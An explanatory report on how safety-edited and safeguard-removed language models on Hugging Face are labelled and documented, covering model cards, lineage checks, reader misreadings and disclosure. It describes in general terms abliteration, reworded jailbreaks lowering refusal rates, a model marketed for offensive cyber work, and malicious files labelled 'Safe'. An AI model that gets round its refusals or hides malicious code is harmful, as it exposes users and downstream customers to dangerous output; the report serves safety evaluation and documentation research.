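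Some models are labeled safe but have little documentation. In April 2025, the pages for RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* and *RealSafe-R1-14B* had the tag "safe" and no card text. A Hugging Face employee later proposed a card for the smallest model in the series, *RealSafe-R1-1.5B*. The proposal kept the tag and consisted mainly of the contents of configuration files. It reported the training loss but no safety test results, and it left the name of the accompanying paper blank.

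The publisher er-abd put the safety claim, "harmless", in the model's name. *Model Card for harmless-dpo-qwen3-4B* names the parent model and the training method, which learns from preference pairs, as in the invented example. It doesn't name the preference data, and its sample prompt is a question about whether the reader would rather travel to the past or the future. Standard training software generates this kind of text automatically, so the team behind the invented model would get something similar if it published its files without editing the card.

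### What happens to a card when others repeat it

Hosting companies and people who make compressed copies of a model often write their own descriptions of it, and sometimes include information that the original publisher left out.

Qwen's card for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL doesn't state an intended use, but two other pages for the model suggest different ones. The page for a compressed copy, also called *Qwen3-4B-SafeRL*, lists the intended use as "Safe RL research & alignment tasks". Featherless, a company that runs models for customers, describes the model on its own *Qwen3-4B-SafeRL* page as optimised for safe conversational applications, which suggests something close to a finished product rather than a research tool.

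A copy's card can also describe the safety edit differently from the original card. Qwen's card describes rewards that came from other AI models. The card for another compressed copy, geoffmunn's *Qwen3-4B-SafeRL-GGUF*, describes a model aligned with human feedback, which Qwen's card doesn't mention.

Featherless' *RealSafe-R1-7B* page lists "Superior Safety" among the model's capabilities and recommends it for uses where safety and robustness matter. The refusal rates it quotes are accurate, but the original card doesn't recommend the model for anything. Tags can also go beyond what the original card supports. In *Improve model card*, Hugging Face employee nielsr proposed adding tags including "guardrail" and "multilingual" to Qwen's model to make it easier to find. However, the model is a chat model, not a filter for other models' output, and Qwen's card has no results by language.

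### Models with safeguards removed

Publishers who remove safeguards usually advertise it, which makes their models easier to count. In the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. "Abliterated" means that someone has found and disabled the part of the model's internal workings that produces refusals. The tagged total is about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public model repositories in a November scan reported by Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

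*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reported a larger count from an earlier search, which found 8,608 repositories by looking for keywords in names, tags and cards. The keywords were broad, including "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", so some of these models may have all their safeguards intact. 10a Labs' narrower count of 3,471 originals is probably a better guide to how many distinct edits people have published. All three counts depend largely on publishers describing their models openly.

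The description is informative on average. Sokhansanj gave 20 of the modified models unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and evading regulations. These models complied with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. The test measured compliance, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or useless. Unmodified models also carry some risk, since they complied with almost a fifth of the requests.

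People mostly seem to run these models themselves. More than half of the repositories use a file format designed for ordinary computers. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models hosted by many companies, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. People who run a model themselves usually have no hosting company to add a filter, so the card may be the only warning they see. A login requirement set by the original developer offers little protection, because someone who re-uploads the model doesn't have to keep it.

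It is unclear how many people use these models. The top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads, but Hugging Face counts downloads rather than users, so someone who starts the same model on a new rented machine each day can add to the total every time.

### The content policy and its enforcement

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a publisher who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for those purposes.

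Toolmakers defend the practice on similar grounds. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a widely used tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. Weidmann calls the safeguards censorship. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute, reports Weidmann's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. Download counts can't confirm or refute this, because they don't record how people use a model.

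According to 何, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, considers unrestricted models useful to professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. But he also told Stokel-Walker that a large public collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, though a ready-made download saves them the effort and gives people without the skill access to unrestricted models. The ethicist Catherine Flick thinks the benefits don't justify the risk. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for abliteration, would prefer researchers to study ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

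Weidmann's argument works better for a general chat model that no longer refuses than for a model advertised as useful in attacks. Stokel-Walker found several models advertised this way. One publisher describes a model as built for offensive cybersecurity and claims to have tested it by generating working ransomware. The model's card discloses an intended use and a test, which most cards for strengthened models omit or report only in part. The disclosure is also fairly direct evidence of a breach of the policy.

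In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed one model of this kind, which its publisher had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same publisher stayed online with labels such as "unrestricted", including a gated model whose card lists a refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests. Models from other publishers with equally explicit descriptions also stayed online. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that model and not the others.

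Hugging Face acts more decisively against files that attack the person who downloads them. Faisal reports that it disabled five repositories containing a hidden Windows trojan, two of which posed as uncensored models. In another case that month, it disabled 13 repositories on the day they appeared, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Researchers can find a trojan by examining the files, but moderators have to rely heavily on a model's name and card to decide what its publisher designed it for, and a publisher who wants to avoid removal can leave the purpose out.

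## How readers misread safety labels and cards

People choosing a model see much the same information as a hub's moderators: a name, some tags, a card and any labels the hub adds. The closest direct evidence on how people choosing a model interpret this information concerns malicious code, not harmful answers. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested the labels that Hugging Face gives to uploaded files and surveyed people who load such files about what makes them feel safe.

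### A "Safe" label on malicious files

Loading a model can run code hidden in its files, so a malicious model can take over the computer that loads it. Hugging Face runs four scanners on uploads to catch such code and shows the most severe result as the final label. If the scanners find nothing, the label is "Safe".

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded six malicious test files, each exploiting a flaw they had found in software for loading or documenting models. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then. Three files got the label "Unsafe" and two got "Safe". The sixth never got a final label because a scanner left it in a queue.

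Both of those files used Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a more secure way to share models, and none of the scanners supported it. Two scanners reported "No issue", one reported "not a pickle" (pickle is a common format that can carry code) and one reported "not a model". The hub summarized these four results as "Safe". The two malicious files therefore carried the same label as two harmless files that the scanners had examined.

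The label was also wrong on two harmless files, which were marked "Unsafe" because they contained a type of component that can carry code, though in this case the component did nothing. Digregorio and colleagues worry that such false alarms will lead users to take warnings less seriously. They uploaded only 11 files in total, far too few to estimate how often the label is wrong.

### How much users trust the word "safe"

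Digregorio and colleagues analysed survey answers from 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Thirty-three specialised in machine learning or AI, and nine in cybersecurity. Respondents read short scripts for loading a shared model and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, without being told that the survey was about security.

The scripts used two popular programming tools, Keras and PyTorch. Each has a setting, `safe_mode` in Keras and `weights_only` in PyTorch, that restricts what a model file can do when it loads.

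| Setting | Mean comfort, off | Mean comfort, on | Worried about hidden code, off | Worried about hidden code, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 83% | 15% |
| `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 53% | 25% |

Some increase in comfort was reasonable, since `safe_mode` blocks one well-known route for hidden code. But Digregorio and colleagues had found three ways around it. In one, Keras ignored the setting without warning when it loaded an older type of file. Keras's developers have since fixed these flaws. Google's security team nevertheless told the researchers not to rely on `safe_mode` for this level of protection, and conceded that it was "maybe a poor name".

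The comparison can't show whether the name caused the larger jump in comfort. It may have contributed, because `safe_mode` suggests a safe result, while `weights_only` describes what the setting does. But with `weights_only` on, users also have to get the model's code separately, which is itself a risk, and comfort with PyTorch was higher to begin with. Showing different people the same setting under different names would be a cleaner test.

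Thirty-nine of the 53 respondents (74%) also said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face.

Digregorio and colleagues recruited a small sample through social media and direct contacts, so they call their findings indicative rather than representative. They also measured how comfortable people said they were, not what people download. Extending the findings from malicious code to a behavioural tag such as "harmless" is an inference. It seems plausible because in both cases the reader sees a reassuring word and not the test behind it. But users may rely less on a behavioural tag, because they can chat with a model to see whether it refuses, whereas most of them cannot see hidden code.

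### Experiments with warnings on chatbots

There appear to be no published experiments on how people interpret behavioural safety tags or badges on downloadable models. The closest experiments tested warnings about chatbots and found that the warnings changed opinions more readily than behaviour.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side, and some participants saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure. It did not reliably change people's willingness to make amends or how far they thought they were in the right, though the experiment can't rule out a small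 effect on the latter, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

More detailed warnings can reduce trust further. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of short texts about the risks of using chatbots for health information. Among 500 participants, the series reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew more about AI did gain confidence, though the researchers measured this knowledge with only two questions. They also did not check whether anyone's decisions improved.

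*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week field study in which 45 frequent chatbot users were given a browser tool that flags problems such as flattery or overconfidence in each answer. Nearly all reported becoming more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily visibly change how they used chatbots.

All three studies tested warnings, and the evidence on reassuring labels is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which trust labels made users trust AI more and another that found no evidence of an increase. The participants in the warning experiments were ordinary chatbot users, while many readers of model cards are developers deciding which model to build on.

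### What publishers and users expect from a card

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use Hugging Face models in GitHub projects. Respondents rated how much ten kinds of information matter when choosing a model. The table shows the share who rated each kind "critical".

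| Information | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Benchmark or leaderboard results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Name of the parent model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Example code | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| Task tag | 31.7% | 19.4% |
| Download statistics | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Likes and other signs of popularity | 2.4% | 8.3% |

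Users in the survey care about documentation, but only a quarter consider the parent model critical information, about half the share among publishers. This is a problem for safety-edited models because their behaviour depends heavily on the parent. The survey's list of items didn't include safety tests, so it doesn't measure how much weight users give them.

Ajibode and colleagues also asked respondents for their three main worries about reusing a model. Among users, 42.1% chose performance that doesn't match the publisher's claims, and 31.6% chose incomplete or unclear documentation. Only 6.3% chose hidden or undocumented models earlier in the model's lineage.

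Publishers and users seem to disagree about where test results belong. Most publishers (65.0%) put them in the README, the text file that introduces a repository, while users most often named the model card (37.7%). Ajibode and colleagues found significant differences of this kind for 16 of 20 types of information and conclude that publishers often put details where users don't expect them.

This conclusion is doubtful for test results. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's documented in AI?* that a Hugging Face model card is the repository's README file. Some publishers and users may have used different names for the same document. The mismatch is more convincing for training settings, which 67.5% of publishers put in the README but 42.0% of users look for in a separate configuration file.

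Only 22% of publishers said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models. About 65% said time pressure always or often gets in the way, and about 40% said the same of the technical difficulty of recording every detail. Twenty-eight percent often lacked a clear standard for what to include, and 18% were often unsure what they could safely or appropriately disclose. That uncertainty could well apply to a safety edit. Trade secrets and competition were less common reasons. About 28% said there is often little demand for detailed documentation, though the users' answers suggest otherwise.

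When a card is incomplete, users search GitHub, papers and forums, run small tests of their own, or pick another model. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Both groups blamed undocumented original models and information scattered across several sites.

To confirm which model a derivative came from, 40.0% of users rely on the hub's metadata, and only 14.7% audit the model or inspect its weights. The publisher supplies that metadata and the hub doesn't seem to verify it, so many users are relying on the publisher's unchecked claim.

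These figures may not reflect what most publishers and users do. About 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users Ajibode and colleagues invited took part, and people who answer a survey about documentation probably care about it more than most. Respondents also described their own habits, and they may be less careful in practice than they reported.

Public discussions roughly indicate what users ask about, and one sample gives little sign that people who download popular models often ask publishers about safety. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Documentation and example code came up 72 times, but bias and content moderation came up only four times. The count for bias and content moderation may be too low, because the researchers left out models whose discussions were mostly political or non-technical.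 One of these was r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity had retrained to answer questions that the original censored.

### Earlier experiments with fuller cards

Research on how people read model cards predates most of today's chat models. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, then 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work without formal training in the field. Both groups examined the card of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

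All ten experts doubted that a non-expert would understand the card or know what to do with it. Six thought its language and layout suited engineers better. Even one of the experts initially misread a table of results, thinking the model did well for a particular group of people before noticing how few examples the result came from.

Crisan and colleagues then built an interactive card that let readers try their own sentences and showed a warning when a result came from a very small group. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card. This is encouraging, but it measures the analysts' impressions, not whether they understood the model correctly. They also gave their opinions of the prototype to the people who had built it.

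Liang and colleagues, who found limitations sections in only 17.4% of cards, also tested whether a more detailed card changes how much people use a model. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change.

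Liang and colleagues added the model cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. A fuller card may increase downloads, but the evidence is weak because the samples were small and the two results conflict.

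Even a reliable increase would not show that readers understood the models better. They may have learned something useful from the cards, or they may have taken a long card as a sign of a good model.

### Four misreadings

The studies suggest several ways a reader can draw a false conclusion from a card or label that contains no false statements. Four are especially relevant to safety-edited models.

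**Readers can mistake "untested" for "passed".** The clearest example is the two malicious Skops files, which the hub labeled "Safe" when it could not check them. A model card can mislead in the same way by leaving out what wasn't tested. Suppose the team behind the invented model reports a low harmful-answer rate from tests in English only and doesn't mention other languages. A developer in Brazil could reasonably assume that the rate also applies in Portuguese. Elangovan and colleagues' tool carries a similar risk, because it displays a message when it detects no issues. That message means only that another language model, checking mostly against a list of 14 categories, found nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how often readers mistake a missing result for a pass, but an explicit "not tested" would at least remove the ambiguity.

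Readers can take a label about one hazard to cover others. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of them with practical experience of AI, and showed them labels for two image-recognition models, designed like the energy labels on household appliances. One rating was for robustness, meaning resistance to deliberately altered images. One interviewee, a solutions engineer, took it to mean that the model "hallucinates very little", although these models only classify pictures. A single interviewee can't show that the mistake is common, but there are plenty of opportunities to make it with safety-edited models. Hugging Face's "Safe" label is about malicious code, so a chat model with all its safeguards removed can get it if the scanners find nothing in its files. Someone looking for a model that won't give dangerous advice could easily misunderstand the label.

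**Readers can mistake the parent's results for the derivative's.** The card that Crisan and colleagues used in their interviews covered technically three models: a general language model, a smaller version of it, and a fine-tuned version of the smaller one. The researchers were unsure how much a card should say about the first two, and combined the text of two cards. Readers of such a card can easily attach a result to the wrong model, which can be a serious mistake. For instance, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was far more likely than its parent to give unsafe answers about self-harm intent. The low rates of lineage tracing in Ajibode and colleagues' survey suggest that many users wouldn't notice the mistake, though the survey didn't test this.

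**Readers may mistake refusal for inability.** A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain the information, because refusal training mainly changes which requests the model answers. *RealSafe-R1-7B* refused nearly all malicious requests, but its refusal rate fell once a second model reworded them, so the high rate did not show that it was unable to answer. A score for dangerous knowledge would be better evidence of inability. EleutherAI published one for its filtered models, but most safety-edited models come with refusal rates alone. There seems to be no study of how often readers confuse refusal with inability. The mistake matters most to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release or modify, because a later change to the weights can remove the refusals and leave the knowledge in place.

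### Whether disclosure helps readers

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that if cards became standard, people could compare models "in a well-informed way". Fuller and clearer cards would help with this only if people read them, understand them and change their decisions as a result.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that legally required disclosures, such as those in loan documents and medical consent forms, rarely help people make good decisions. They argue that many people don't read disclosures, that those who do often lack the background to understand them, and that some would rather not make the decision at all. Each disclosure also competes for attention with all the others a person receives. They doubt that simpler wording can solve the problem, because the choices themselves are complicated.

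Most model cards are voluntary, so the argument about legal mandates doesn't directly apply to them, but the argument about readers does. A developer with 20 candidate models is unlikely to study 20 long cards. One of Crisan and colleagues' experts said that some people consult documentation only when they run into a problem, and a developer may not see any problem when a model answers harmful requests. Warnings that appear everywhere are also easy to ignore, and among the 100 most-downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' study, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer.

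People who download models may differ from borrowers and patients because they have technical skills, choose models as part of their work, and can test a model before they rely on it. The survey by Ajibode and colleagues gives this view some support. Users rated documentation second only to model size, and many said they ran their own tests when a card was incomplete. Zhou and colleagues found that people with more AI knowledge gained more confidence from risk information, which also fits this view, though confidence is weak evidence of good judgement.

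Digregorio and colleagues' survey is harder to reconcile with the reply. All 53 respondents had experience with shared models, and most specialised in AI. With `safe_mode` on, only four of the 44 who were not security specialists still worried about hidden code, compared with four of the nine who were. The numbers are tiny, but knowledge of the particular hazard seems to be the relevant skill, and general experience with models seems a poor substitute for it. By the same reasoning, a good software engineer may not know what a harmful-answer rate leaves out.

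The reply also assumes that developers look for safety information. Ajibode and colleagues didn't ask about it, and the threads that Liu and colleagues read rarely mentioned it. Testing a model is only a partial substitute for reading the card, because a developer building a customer service chatbot will mostly test whether it answers customers well. The technical skill of hub users therefore gives us reason to expect cards to work better than loan documents, but not to expect most readers to notice a gap the card doesn't point out.

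A card can still be worthwhile if only a few people read it closely. The detailed cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment took less than an hour each, and one careful reader at a hosting company could keep an unsuitable model away from thousands of customers who will probably never see the card. If a shop builds a chatbot on the invented model, the shop's customers benefit from the card only if its developer reads and acts on it.

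## Recording the parent model and the edit

The shop's developer can't interpret a test result without knowing which model the team edited and how. A fall in the harmful-answer rate from 20% to 5% means little if nobody can tell which model scored 20%. The record of the parent model and the edit therefore comes before any test.

### What to record and who needs it

The first entry is the exact version of the parent model. On Hugging Face, the `base_model` field takes the name of a repository, whose files can change after the team downloads them. The team can also copy the commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the repository, into the text of the card. Anyone rerunning the comparison between the two models needs the hash to get the same files.

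The parent model may also be a derivative. The safety card template that Chae and colleagues propose has entries for further pretraining, merging and changes to the architecture. Engineers need these details when they add something to the model. Han and Takahashi tried to attach their safety adapter to a 27-billion-parameter coding model whose publisher had pruned it (removed some of its weights) and retrained it. Only part of the adapter fitted, because some of the weights no longer had the same layout. A company's lawyers need the whole chain because an ancestor's licence may still apply. Few users trace a model's lineage beyond the immediate parent, so the team should record as much of the lineage as it knows and state where its knowledge ends.

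One sentence can often describe the edit method, giving the kind of training, the weights it changed, and whether the publisher merged the result into the model. An operator who wants to be able to detach the edit needs a separate adapter, so whether the edit was merged may determine whether the model suits them.

The entry on training data should cover the number of examples, their source and language, and what the team filtered out. Testers need these details because a model can do unusually well on requests it saw in training. Han and Takahashi guarded against this by building their adapter from about 60% of each test set's prompts and scoring models only on the rest. A publisher who trains on part of a public dataset should say which part, so that others can leave it out of their tests.

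The record should also name any model that wrote or scored the training data, to avoid the problem of hidden heritage. Chae and colleagues' template separates models that wrote examples, models whose answers the new model imitated, models that scored answers, and models used only for testing. It also covers how much of the AI feedback people checked. A company that cares how a chatbot handles politics or religion needs this entry because the refusals may reflect another developer's rules. Testers need it when they choose a judge model, because a judge that also scored the training data would be grading answers that training had shaped to score well with it.

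The record should then state which behaviour the edit targets and whether the edit increases or reduces it, because a model's name is not a reliable guide. ReAligned-Qwen3.5-27B sounds like a model with stronger safeguards, but Han and Takahashi summarise the safety note on its card as "Re-alignment; fewer refusals". A school choosing a model for pupils could easily be misled by the name.

Finally, people who download the model need a list of its files, with each file's precision and format and whether it contains full weights or an adapter. Hugging Face recommends putting quantised versions in a separate repository and linking them through `base_model`. The team should also publish each file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, so that anyone who finds a copy on another site can check that it matches the file the team tested.

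### Why the parent must be exact

Developers release many models in two versions. The raw pretrained model has learned to continue text, and the chat version was trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Their names are easy to confuse because developers label them differently. Llama-3.2-1B is Meta's raw model, and the chat version adds "Instruct" to the name, while Qwen3-1.7B is Alibaba's chat version, and the raw model adds "Base". If a card says only "based on Llama 3.2 1B", the reader can't be sure which version was the parent.

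The publisher ahczhg made *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO* from Meta's raw model, using 400 examples of good answers and 100 preference pairs from a content-safety dataset. The card is precise about the parent, the method and the training settings. Its table compares the model with "Base Llama 3.2" and lists its safety awareness as "Enhanced" without giving scores.

Han and Takahashi tested this model, which they call Aegis, and both of Meta's versions. The scores below, derived from their figures, run from 0 to 100, and higher is better in every column.

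| Model | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3 | 26.5 | 30.9 |
| Aegis | 41.6 | 31.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 |

Aegis is therefore probably "enhanced" compared with the raw model, though a gain of 3.3 points is small for a test in which all three judge models agreed on only 22% of answers. Comparing it with Meta's chat version leads to the opposite conclusion. Aegis scored far lower on safety and cyber misuse and was no better at answering harmless requests, so Meta's version is the better choice for safety.

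Han and Takahashi list the safety gap under fine-tuning degradation, which is misleading in this case. ahczhg's training can't have weakened the chat version's safeguards, because Aegis never had them.

A publisher who starts from a base model should name it exactly and report how the edited model compares with both the base model and the developer's chat version. The first comparison measures the edit's effect, and the second is the one most people need when choosing a model. The hypothetical team started from a chat model, so one comparison serves both purposes.

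### What can be carried over from the parent's card

By default, the team should not carry over any of the parent's safety claims without a new test. The template by Chae and colleagues likewise limits a card's safety properties to one release and checkpoint (one saved set of weights).

Publishers have good reason not to make an exception for small edits, because a small change in the weights does not show that behaviour stayed the same. Han and Takahashi measured how far one set of weights in a middle layer had moved from the developer's chat version. In a derivative of Qwen3-1.7B trained to use software tools, those weights differed by 0.1%, but the model scored 18 points higher than the chat version on safety and 30 points lower on answering harmless requests. A programming derivative of the same model differed by 1.9% and scored 13 points lower on safety. The measure covers only a small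 part of each model, so other parts may have changed more.

Some statements remain true after an edit because they describe the parent's history rather than the derivative's behaviour. The team's 2,000 pairs can't change which text the original developer used or when it stopped collecting. These statements still need careful wording, because even if the parent was trained only on licensed text, the same is true of the derivative only if the team's own data was also licensed.

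If the parent model's developer reported a bias or a recurrent failure, it is sensible to assume that the edited model still has the problem until somebody tests for it. Reassurances need more care than warnings because a mistaken reassurance may lead to harm, while a mistaken warning makes the reader somewhat more cautious than necessary.

| Statement on the parent's card | What to do with it |
|---|---|
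| Sources and cut-off date of the original training data | Keep as a fact about the parent, and add the new data |
| Known biases and failures | Keep as a warning, marked "not retested" |
| Harmful-answer rates and jailbreak results | Show only beside a new result from the same test |
| Estimates of dangerous knowledge | Retest, or give the reasons for expecting no change |

The last row allows for arguments like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss-safeguard, that the fine-tuning had used no relevant new data. A small publisher that can't afford a full test may have to rely on such an argument, but should label it in the card as an argument and not a measurement.

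Chae and colleagues advise publishers to refer to the parent's card without copying it word for word, and to mark which sections are still valid. The simplest way is to put inherited statements in their own section, each with a source and a status. For example, the team could write, "From the parent's card, version of 2 September 2026. Not retested after the edit." The date matters because the parent's developer may later rewrite the card.

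### Checking lineage from the weights

Hub data on lineage is mostly self-declared, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier study's finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face list no parent. Comparing weights can partly verify what publishers do declare. In Han and Takahashi's measurements, raw Llama and Aegis both differed from Meta's chat version by 18.3%, while five other derivatives differed by less than 4%. The identical figures would be expected if Aegis came from the raw model, because ahczhg reports training only the attention weights, which this measurement doesn't cover.

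Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, also called modelDNA, compares a model with 37 well-known base models. It reads between 100 and 300 MB from a 7-billion-parameter model that takes up about 15 GB, and needs about two minutes. It takes its samples from the same positions in every model with the same layout, and then compares four things:

- how widely the weights vary in each layer, from the first layer to the last;
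- small sets of scaling weights and offsets, which keep their pattern even under heavy further training;
- the sampled weights themselves, position by position;
- a mathematical summary of each sampled layer, its singular values, which stays the same under some rearrangements of the weights.

The tool combines these into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and only suggestive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90.

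Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on models whose publishers had documented their parentage. It ranked the true parent first for all 13 models they scored, and none of the 107 wrong pairings reached the threshold. The highest score for a wrong pairing was 0.66, and the lowest for a correct one was 0.94. These results are strong, but the test was small. Zero errors in 107 wrong pairings is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, and on a hub with almost 3 million repositories, even a far lower rate would produce many false matches.

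Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool like modelDNA can make, and they accept more missed matches to avoid it. A missed match leaves readers no worse informed than before, but a false match can make the public believe that a developer copied a model or lied about its origin. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied the derivation, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. People argued over the figure for days before anyone compared it with the values for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. modelDNA therefore prints such background values next to its scores and describes a match as "statistically consistent with derivation". It treats a missing parent entry as missing information, not as a false statement.

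The tool has limitations that matter for safety edits. It can't always distinguish closely related models, and a fine-tune may match two versions of the same base model equally well. It classified one lightly fine-tuned model as a quantised copy, so it might also misclassify a light safety edit as compression. It can't detect that a model learned from another model's output, because no weights pass between them. Readers usually have to rely on the publisher to identify models that generated or scored the training data.

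A match also doesn't show which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for determining this using a third model from the same family, the witness. Suppose one of the two models is the parent of both the other model and the witness. The changes that lead from the parent to its two children usually point in unrelated directions. The changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the other child overlap, because both start by undoing the first child's own training. The method therefore picks as the parent whichever of the two models has less overlap between the changes leading to the other model and those leading to the witness.

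If the two children changed by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the similarity is 0 measured from the parent and about 0.71 measured from a child. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that the rule works whenever ρ < λ/2, where ρ is the similarity between the two children's changes and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. A light edit makes λ small. If the witness changed ten times as much as the invented model, the rule would fail once ρ reached 0.05. Similarities are usually much lower than that, and averaging over several witnesses also helps.

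With one witness, the method got the direction right in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the hub's self-declared metadata, so the figure measures agreement with publishers' claims. The method was weaker at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Readers need this distinction to know whether a model came from a developer's chat version or only shares a raw parent with it.

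An error rate of nearly 5% is acceptable for deciding which lineages to examine more closely but too high for a public accusation, since getting the direction wrong would make the original developer look like the copyist. Neither method can establish intent, and someone may have just typed the wrong name into the `base_model` field. The invented team could run such a check on its own model before publishing, mainly to catch this kind of mistake.

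### How much of the edit to publish

Details that help a tester understand an edit can also help someone undo it. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could misuse the adapters they built to strengthen refusals to weaken them instead. They plan to publish their code and test splits openly but release the adapters in stages after a review of possible misuse, though they don't claim that this rules misuse out.

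*SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for measuring and repairing safety lost in fine-tuning, and describes another form of partial disclosure. The release includes models with weakened refusals so that others can reproduce the research, but these models come out in stages. The licence permits research and audits and forbids using the material to degrade the safety of deployed models. It may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it will do little to stop an anonymous user.

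Developers have good reason to disclose their method in full, at least for edits that add safeguards. A person who wants the invented model without its extra refusals can download the parent, which is already public. Withholding the method would therefore do little to stop that person, but it would prevent outside testers from repeating the work or finding its flaws. Secrecy can also hide poor work. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and a developer could cite safety to justify a short model card.

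Partial disclosure makes more sense for components that work on many models, such as Han and Takahashi's adapters, each of which fits a whole model family. It also makes more sense for training data that is harmful in itself. In a set of preference pairs about harmful requests, for example, some of the rejected answers may contain the instructions that the edit teaches the model to withhold. When an edit removes safeguards, the method also becomes more sensitive, because others could repeat it on models that still have theirs.

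The team should still include the basic record: the parent model, the general method, the source and size of the data, the targeted behaviour and the checksums. These give an attacker almost no help. If the team withholds other details, it should say which and why, and tell researchers how to ask for access.

### The record for the invented model

Every name and number in this record is invented.

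| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent | ExampleLab/Chat-8B-Instruct, commit 7c41e09, downloaded 2 September 2026 |
| Earlier derivations | ExampleLab trained it from its own raw model, Chat-8B-Base. No merges declared. Use of other models' output unknown |
| Edit method | Preference training of an adapter on the attention weights, then merged into the model |
| Training data | 2,000 preference pairs in English. The team wrote all the requests |
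| Models that wrote or scored the data | ExampleWriter-32B wrote both answers to each request. ExampleJudge-12B chose the better one. The team checked a random 400 choices and corrected 31 |
| Targeted behaviour | More refusals of requests for help with threats, harassment, fraud and weapons. No change intended on political topics |
| Files released | Full 16-bit weights, and a 4-bit copy in a separate repository, with checksums for both |
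| Inherited statements | Facts about the parent's training data and its known biases, marked "not retested". No safety scores |
| Withheld | The worse answer in each pair, because some are harmful. Researchers can request access |

The team should also correct the scoring entry if it later checks more pairs. The entry currently implies an error rate of about 8%, so around 124 of the 1,600 unchecked pairs probably teach the model to prefer the worse answer. This gives testers good reason to look for harmful requests that the parent model refused but the edited model answers.

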